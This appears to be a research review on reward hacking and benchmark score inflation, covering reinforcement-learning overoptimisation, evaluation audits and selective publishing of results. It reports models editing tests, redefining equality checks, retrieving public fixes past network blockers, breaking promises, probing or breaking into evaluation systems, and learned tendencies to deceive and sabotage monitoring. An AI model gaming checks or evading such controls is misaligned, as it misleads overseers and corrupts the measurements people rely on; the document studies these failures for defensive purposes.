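If the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent random error, either normally distributed or small and bounded, the gold score would lag further and further behind the proxy but never fall. So the selection for luck that Manheim and Garrabrant describe can't fully explain the fall.

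Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

Gao and colleagues also tried a remedy, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. This had the same effect as stopping training early, changing how far along the curve the model ended up without improving the curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

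*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the law to methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences used as the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fit these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. That is somewhat surprising, because the formula came from a setting with an explicit proxy score and these methods have none. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, which developers pay for, without finding an explicit formula for its effect, and it treats accurate laws as a goal still to be reached.

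The smooth curve is also specific to graders like reward models. A reward model is slightly wrong about many answers, so a language model gradually learns to exploit those errors. A test program is usually right, except for a few loopholes that give full marks. Skalse and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, which is closer to what happens when a coding model discovers a loophole.

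### A coding model that fetched the answers

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the clearest published example. It describes a coding model trained on many tasks made from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. Each task contains the broken code, and the reward depends mainly on whether the model's repair passes the tests. The real repair is public, though, and a copy of the project can contain it in its later history. The team therefore applied the standard protections, removing the stored branches, tags and links to the online original.

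That worked until the later stages of reinforcement learning, when the model began to reconnect its copy of the project to GitHub or download the project's history with general-purpose tools. The team couldn't cut off the network, because programmers need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it made the harness block any command that contains both a link to the project and a word associated with network access, and return a message that the action is prohibited.

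The team tracked the model's SWE-bench Verified score during training with and without this blocker. Without it, the model learned on its own to retrieve the true solutions through version-control commands as it became more capable. With it, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. After reading transcripts by hand, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the cheating. The released model scored between 70.6% and 71.3% on the benchmark, depending on the scaffold.

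The score alone could not have revealed the problem. SWE-bench Verified also uses public software projects, so an unblocked model's score could rise because the model got better at coding or because it got better at copying. Reading the transcripts showed which it was.

The rule's reliability is less clear, because it only recognises certain combinations of words. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper from the Qwen team, lists shortcuts a coding model can take. It can download the finished fix or search issue trackers and package archives for it. It can change the test settings, weaken the tests, or write code that recognises the visible test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A rule about project links would miss most of these.

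*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same fault in task environments used to train Qwen3-32B, where nobody had properly deleted the future changes. The Xiaomi team counted telltale version-control commands in the model's attempts and found that it was earning rewards by looking at those changes. The team cleaned the environments and then repeatedly checked that its own model wasn't cheating. This is reassuring about that one exploit, but the Qwen team had done similar cleaning and saw the new tricks only later in training.

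Rogero describes a more serious failure of patching at OpenAI in 2026. Models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control of it. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. In Rogero's view, OpenAI had been reinforcing the models for working together to find exploits the whole time.

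Making environments harder to exploit helps, as most of the sources Rogero reviews agree. But it only closes the loopholes that people have found, and a model that attempts thousands of tasks many times over is likely to find others.

### How good does a cheating penalty have to be?

Developers can also leave the loophole open and penalise models for using it. According to Rogero, the Qwen team reduced cheating by monitoring and penalising specific patterns, but did not eliminate it.

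The two-action example shows why partial success is likely. Suppose a detector catches a share *c* of the cheating attempts and sets their reward to 0. Cheating then earns 1 − *c* on average, against 0.6 for honest attempts, so training makes cheating less common only if *c* is above 40%. On a harder task, where honest attempts pass 5% of the time, the detector has to catch more than 95%. Below that, cheating earns a higher average reward than honest attempts, and the update makes it more common.

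A harsher penalty lowers the detection rate needed to make cheating earn less than honest attempts. If a caught attempt earns −1 instead of 0, the average reward for cheating is 1 − 2*c*, and on the hard task the detector needs to catch only about 48%. But a harsher penalty also does more damage when the detector mistakenly flags an honest attempt, and the model may learn to avoid good habits that resemble cheating. The detector has the least room for error on hard tasks, which are the ones developers most want the model to learn from.

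Even with a good detector, penalising cheating can shift the model towards kinds of cheating the detector can't recognise. Penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can also teach it to cheat without mentioning it there.

### Why some models cheat more readily

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce cheating. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes building about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to provoke cheating. Getting models to cheat was harder than the group expected. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models don't readily carry cheating over from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did so much more readily in the group's supervised training experiments.

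This result is compatible with Xiaomi's experience, which also involved a Qwen 3 model, because the two set-ups differ. Looking up future changes works on task after task, so the reward can reinforce it even if the model finds it only occasionally. With 26 different exploits, each gets fewer successes, and learning one helps with the next only if the model generalises. The formula from the previous section also predicts that training hardly changes how often a model uses an exploit it almost never tries.

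Models can also learn to game a training objective without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites an X-ray classifier trained with supervised learning to spot pneumonia. It had partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### The goblins

Gaming a reward can also be harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several versions of ChatGPT came to mention mythical creatures so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The pattern grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

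OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The grader was supposed to reward playful language in general, and mentioning a goblin was an easy way to be playful.

The bonus for mentioning a goblin needn't have been large. Suppose eight answers to one question are equally good, but four of them earn 0.82 instead of 0.80 because they mention a goblin. GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so it reinforces these four answers exactly as strongly as it would reinforce four passes in a group with four failures. OpenAI's algorithm may differ, but any method that scales rewards this way turns a small, consistent bias into a strong signal when the answers are otherwise alike.

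More surprisingly, the habit spread beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI gives two reasons: reinforcement learning doesn't reliably confine a learned behaviour to the conditions that produced it, and the company reused model outputs as supervised training data, so a tic in one model's answers became an example for the next. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

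OpenAI investigated after the fact and doesn't report retraining a model without the faulty reward to see whether the goblins disappear. Still, its explanation is convincing because it compared outputs on the same tasks and the goblins were concentrated in one personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though the Nerdy personality was never available in it. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to limit these mentions.

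### When cheating spreads to other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to reward hack also became drastically more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. The training hadn't directly rewarded any of these behaviours.

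Anthropic then tried the usual fix, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. This removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was fixed. The result suggests that corrective training, like a narrow reward, is reliable mainly in the kinds of situations it covers.

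Rewarding a model for copying an answer key can make it more willing to sabotage research. One plausible explanation is that training rewards the model for cheating when the instructions imply it should solve the task honestly. The update can then strengthen a general tendency to disregard what the developers want, as well as the particular trick. That tendency also affects the model's behavior in situations that have nothing to do with tests.

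Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, a remedy based on this idea. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheats and earns the reward, but because its instructions allow the cheating, training reinforces following instructions, however dubious. The developers still learn where their graders are weak. After training, they remove the permission.

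Inoculation prompting doesn't repair the reward, so a model that copies a fix with permission still gets no practice at fixing the bug. The method also relies on the model behaving differently once the permission is gone, which it may not always do. Rogero cites *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), in which Dubiński and colleagues argue that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour behind contextual triggers. A model may then pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when something in its situation resembles the training. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why the method works, and Anthropic recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

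### Following the grader instead of the user

If training on flawed rewards teaches a model something broader than individual tricks, that should be measurable. Measuring it is difficult because a model that aims to help and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by creating a conflict between helping and what the grader rewards. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked with versions of the same model that it had trained on invented documents.

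Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. The researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy tends to write the form that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader. If each tends to write the form that users prefer in its documents, the model is following users.

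The documents in this design describe only what people and graders prefer, never what AI models do, because the model might otherwise just imitate that behaviour. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt, since capable models recognise such a prompt as a test and pick the answer that makes them look good. They also always set two preferences against each other, because when they changed only one, models tended to infer that everybody else wanted the same thing.

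To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could tell them apart. It mostly could, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

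The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the o3 released to the public. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to favor the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or (as a control) a fictional European law. The gaps between parties changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and inconsistent on the others.

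In a version of the experiment about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one rewarding finished tasks and the other honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
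|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one. An ordinary honesty test would therefore rank the late checkpoint as better behaved if it expected the test to reward honesty. When the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, it broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before any of the documents. Earlier training may have already taught it that graders reward finished tasks, though the experiment can't prove this. In a second task, about falsifying regulatory reports, the gap between the two kinds of documents was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

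Training on cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had separately trained gpt-oss-120b to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the original model shifted towards the grader's preferred list style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to edit them. This fits with what Anthropic saw and with EleutherAI's finding that gpt-oss models generalise cheating easily.

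Højmark and colleagues caution that the o3 result comes from a single training run and that the tasks are short compared with the work companies now give such models. They had to adjust the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a weak result on a new model would be hard to interpret. They also warn that training on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways.

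Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where it had written nothing about being graded. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least part of that reward had depended on the model keeping track of its grader.

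If a model has learned to work out what the grader rewards, penalizing one kind of cheating or correcting a reward later may only teach it more about the grader. The model would then stop cheating where it expects a check, and its behavior in training would look the same as if it had stopped altogether. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training, since a sudden jump in the grader's influence could indicate that the reward has started to reinforce something the developers don't want. They haven't yet tested whether this would catch a real case in time.

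## How do models and developers inflate evaluation scores?

Models can use the same tricks in evaluations as in training, which raises their published scores. Even when a model doesn't use these tricks, developers can raise its score by testing many versions or repeating a test and publishing the best result.

Evaluators have to decide which unexpected solutions count as gaming. For measurement purposes, NIST, the US government's standards agency, judges a solution by whether it fits the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that a shortcut was unwelcome. It reasons that a score earned in a way the evaluator didn't intend may not predict performance outside the test. Shortcuts also make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of their instructions.

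### Looking up the answer

Public fixes can leak into an evaluation, as they did into the Qwen team's training tasks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. During a training run of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model, its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long repairs to real software projects, jumped by 20% over one weekend to about 64%. That was enough to put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger ones. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump.

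The model had been searching the projects' later history for the real fixes. After Poolside deleted that history, models downloaded the projects from GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the evaluation's own software needed it. With GitHub blocked, models searched web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries.

Some of these searches weren't clearly cheating. In one command-line task, the model found a small published program on its author's website and took ideas from it without copying it. Adams and colleagues don't dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of a programmer's skill. By NIST's criterion, the answer depends on whether the task's designer wanted to test the ability to write the program unaided or to produce it by any normal means.

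Like the Qwen team, Poolside's team found it impractical to cut off web access altogether, so it added a sentence to each task forbidding the model to use online solutions or copy from elsewhere in the project. In early tests on a checkpoint especially prone to cheating, this reduced the cheating but didn't end it.

### How much of a score comes from copying?

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, audited 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). Another model read each transcript, without knowing whether the attempt had passed, and judged whether Opus had retrieved the known fix. It judged that Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% were retrieved solutions.

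Cursor then removed the project history and blocked internet access except to approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The score fell much less than the audit might suggest. If Opus could have solved none of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved, its score should have dropped to about 32% (37% of 87.1%). It apparently could solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself and copied anyway. Ignoring the copying overstated its ability by 14 points, while counting every copied answer as a failure would have understated it by about 41. These estimates assume that the auditing model judged correctly and that the sealed harness stopped all retrieval, although Jain describes the network control as only a best effort.

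Cursor has an interest in this result, since Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and Cursor has one. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap in the study, with its score falling from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Another repair of the same benchmark had a similar effect. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), when the developers of SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Results vary between runs, but if blocking the leaks had made no difference, about as many results should have changed each way. The 15 therefore give a rough estimate of how many passes would have become failures by chance, which leaves about 170 that depended on the leaks.

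Copying can also be rare enough to have little effect. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find facts on the web that are hard to find. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the encoded answers online and decoded them. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones in Anthropic's analysis.

The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company's report on its tests of the model, records two revised scores. In the version of the test where several copies of the model work together, a better detector flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight of them, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. For the single-model version, Anthropic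 marked the three flagged answers as failures without rerunning the problems, and that score also fell by 0.24 points.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model can pass a task without solving it if the tests accept wrong answers. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to write incorrect repairs that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and succeeded on 28.5% of them. Across 134 submissions by leading models, pass rates were about 14 percentage points higher on such tasks than on tasks with stronger tests that people had rated equally difficult. Weak tests inflate scores whether a model cheats or makes an honest mistake, so this gap doesn't prove that the models cheated.

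Rajan's method can't distinguish cheating from mistakes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from existing coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that required 5. They told the models to follow the instructions if the tests contradicted them, and not to edit the tests. Any pass was therefore a cheat, and an ideal model would score 0%.

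GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks taken from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks taken from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as recognising the test inputs or redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true. One trick that can satisfy even contradictory tests is to count calls to the function and return a different answer each time.

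These rates measure how models respond when they can't succeed honestly. Cheating probably accounts for a much smaller share of an ordinary benchmark score, because most ordinary tasks have honest solutions.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often the models cheated. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The same change cut o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench tasks, letting the models stop and flag a problem for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

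Instructions helped less in other experiments. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven leading models were judged to have taken them in 57.1% of runs. Telling the models to produce valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and they often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates leading models, a model cheated in 80% of attempts both with no special instruction and when told not to cheat, and in 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The published rates are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per instruction, so the rise to 95% may be due to chance.

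One likely reason for the difference is that Zhong and colleagues' strict prompt gave the model something acceptable to do instead of passing, while the instruction "do not cheat" on its own leaves the model with the same impossible or tedious task.

### Cheating in the UK government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on hacking tasks that involve finding a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Models may hack only this target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on) and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

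*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often five models tried to cheat, over 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs are independent, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The three GPT models are too close to rank, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is about three times its own standard error.

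AISI treats its figures as minimums because the model that screened the transcripts may have missed some attempts. In Zhong and colleagues' study, screening models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

An attempt to cheat raises a published score only if it succeeds and the evaluators miss it. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as the institute knows, those results include no successful cheats. This checking takes time, however, and cheating can make a result unusable, as it largely did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

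Asking the models about their attempts to cheat didn't help much, since they called the attempts wrong less than half the time. Some described them as allowed, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often left out the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

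### Do more capable models cheat more?

AISI saw no clear trend with capability. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. At Cursor, the score gap between the open and sealed harnesses grew with each new Claude model and stayed fairly small for GPT models. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repair tasks in several programming languages.

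| Model and effort setting | Open harness | Sealed harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open harness but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so sealing the harness removes more than half of the apparent progress. GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 in the open harness but scores slightly below it in the sealed one.

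*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature by itself, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every leading model passed nearly all the visible tests, and smaller models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden results. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking. But some of it is probably lack of skill, since a weaker programmer who honestly builds each feature may also fail to make them work together.

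Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied shortcuts on science and mathematics questions. When they couldn't solve a problem properly, weaker models took shortcuts more often than stronger models did, but the stronger models' shortcuts more often produced answers that the grader accepted. The effect on the score is roughly the product of three shares: how often the model gets stuck, how often it then takes a shortcut, and how often the grader accepts the result.

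AISI counted attempted shortcuts, while Cursor measured their effect on the score, so both could be right about the same models. In a made-up example, a weak model gets stuck on 60% of tasks, takes a shortcut on 50% of those and gets credit for 10% of the shortcuts. It takes shortcuts on 30% of tasks and gains 3 points. A strong model gets stuck on 20% of tasks, takes a shortcut on 30% of those and gets credit for 80% of the shortcuts. It takes shortcuts on only 6% of tasks but gains 4.8 points.

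Task difficulty also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step office and programming tasks that contained shortcuts. One task was to pick certain records out of a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file used by the grader that already contained the answers, and finished in two steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks. On harder versions, which had larger data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts, they cheated 1.8% and 1.2% of the time, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for the two Claude models are not statistically significant on their own, but all 13 models cheated at least as often on the harder versions. A rate of zero on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a hard one.

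Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same base model and different later training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, cheated 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, cheated 13.9% of the time. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap. The result fits AISI's view that cheating depends on a developer's training methods as well as the model's capability.

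That would also explain how cheating could decline as models become more capable. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that confirmed cheating on five benchmarks generally rose from one model release to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. However, the models didn't all have the same access to project histories and the web, so some of the changes may reflect different opportunities to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported earlier. But it tested each model only three times on each of 20 tasks, and 60 attempts are too few to rule out a cheating rate of a few per cent.

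### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers can inflate a score by choosing which results to publish, even if the model answers every question honestly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

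If all 27 versions are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score selects for luck, as it does with training checkpoints. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value.

Arena ratings work like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. With 1,000 votes against equal opponents and no ties, the standard error is about 11 points.

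| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In rating points, with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

The first few extra versions raise the expected top score the most. An equally good rival that tests only one version will on average appear 22 points behind, although visitors would choose each model half the time. Ordinary significance tests don't protect against this. One version has about a 2% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, but with 27 versions, the chance that at least one does is about 46%.

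Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the best one is also sensible engineering. If the true differences between versions are as large as the differences due to chance, the winner will score about 2.8 standard errors above the average version, and half of that lead will be real. The developer should release that version but publish its score from a new set of votes. If the site keeps collecting votes after the release and pools them with the earlier ones, the 22-point excess will shrink to about 2 points by 10,000 votes. The inflation is therefore largest at launch, when the score gets the most attention.

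Singh and colleagues recommend that the site stop developers from withdrawing scores and limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. By the arithmetic above, a limit of three would cut the excess from 22 points to 9. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the rest.

Private testing also gives developers more of Arena's data. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such a model may really please Arena's visitors more, but its rating becomes a poorer guide to how it performs elsewhere.

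Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals'. They disclose this and acknowledge that the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large companies. Their stake in the results makes independent checks useful, but much of the analysis rests on records of which models were matched against each other, and the statistical effect of choosing the best score is the same whoever calculates it.

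### When the tested model isn't the released one

A developer can inflate a model's score by publishing results from a different version than the one it releases. Collecting more votes can't correct this, though it can correct a score inflated by luck from testing many versions. In 2025 reports accused Meta of boosting the results of Llama 4, the family that includes Maverick, by publishing scores from an internal version. Meta denied it. Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

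Singh and colleagues point out that nothing in the Arena's rules guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. A developer could enter a version tuned to please voters. However many people voted, and however accurately the rating measured that version, customers would learn little from it about the model they were getting.

### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

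OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a blog post that listed many scores. It published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down and later put it back. OpenAI told Forlini, a reporter at *Fortune*, that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the scores. She compared copies that the Internet Archive had saved that afternoon. Several numbers had changed by the time the post became widely visible, and some changed again the next day.

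| Figure in the announcement | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

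On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed the same, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then settled at 14.6. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth, then back to a third.

Other changes worked against Astra. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and that of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. On a cybersecurity test, Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. OpenAI was considering restoring the lower figure because the higher one came from a setting that customers can't buy.

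OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the scores reflected its best estimate of how well the models people could use performed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because all these settings tend to change in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed in an evaluation whenever they revise a score.

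Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They pointed out that a company can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions and that higher scores help its marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card gave barely any details about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

The archived pages don't show whether OpenAI was correcting errors or choosing flattering runs, since both would produce the same edits. Some changes favoured rivals, and the hallucination rates returned to their first values, which is evidence against a consistent effort to flatter Astra. But the version with the largest mathematics lead was online when most readers could first open the post, and OpenAI replaced the numbers within about a day, leaving anyone who had copied them with outdated figures.

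The post also said in a disclaimer that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings that control how long the model works. Picking the best setting is a smaller form of the selection on Chatbot Arena. If five settings were equally good, the best score would be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. More effort usually helps, so part of the best setting's lead is real, but readers can't tell how much without the score at each setting.

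In November 2025, Anthropic corrected a launch chart of Claude Opus 4.5's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. According to the change log in the model's *System Card* (2025), the chart had shown scores on the public test set. Anthropic had also wrongly stated that it trained only on the public training set, when its training data had drawn on the public test set too. The scores may therefore have included puzzles the model had trained on. Anthropic replaced those scores with ones that the benchmark's maintainers had measured on puzzles outside the training data.

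## What happens to old results when a benchmark is corrected?

When maintainers correct a benchmark, every model already tested on it is left with a score from an outdated version, whereas OpenAI's edit to its GPT-6 Astra scores changed the figures in one blog post. Whether the old scores are still useful depends on what the maintainers changed. They can correct wrong answers, remove faulty tasks, change the harness or replace the whole test, and news reports tend to call all four an "update".

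| Change | Do old and new scores stay comparable? | What old models need |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting answers or a faulty grader | Yes, once the maintainers have re-marked old attempts | Re-marking of saved answers, or a new run if the question changed |
| Removing tasks | Yes, once the maintainers have recalculated old totals | A saved result for each task |
| Changing the harness | No | A new run |
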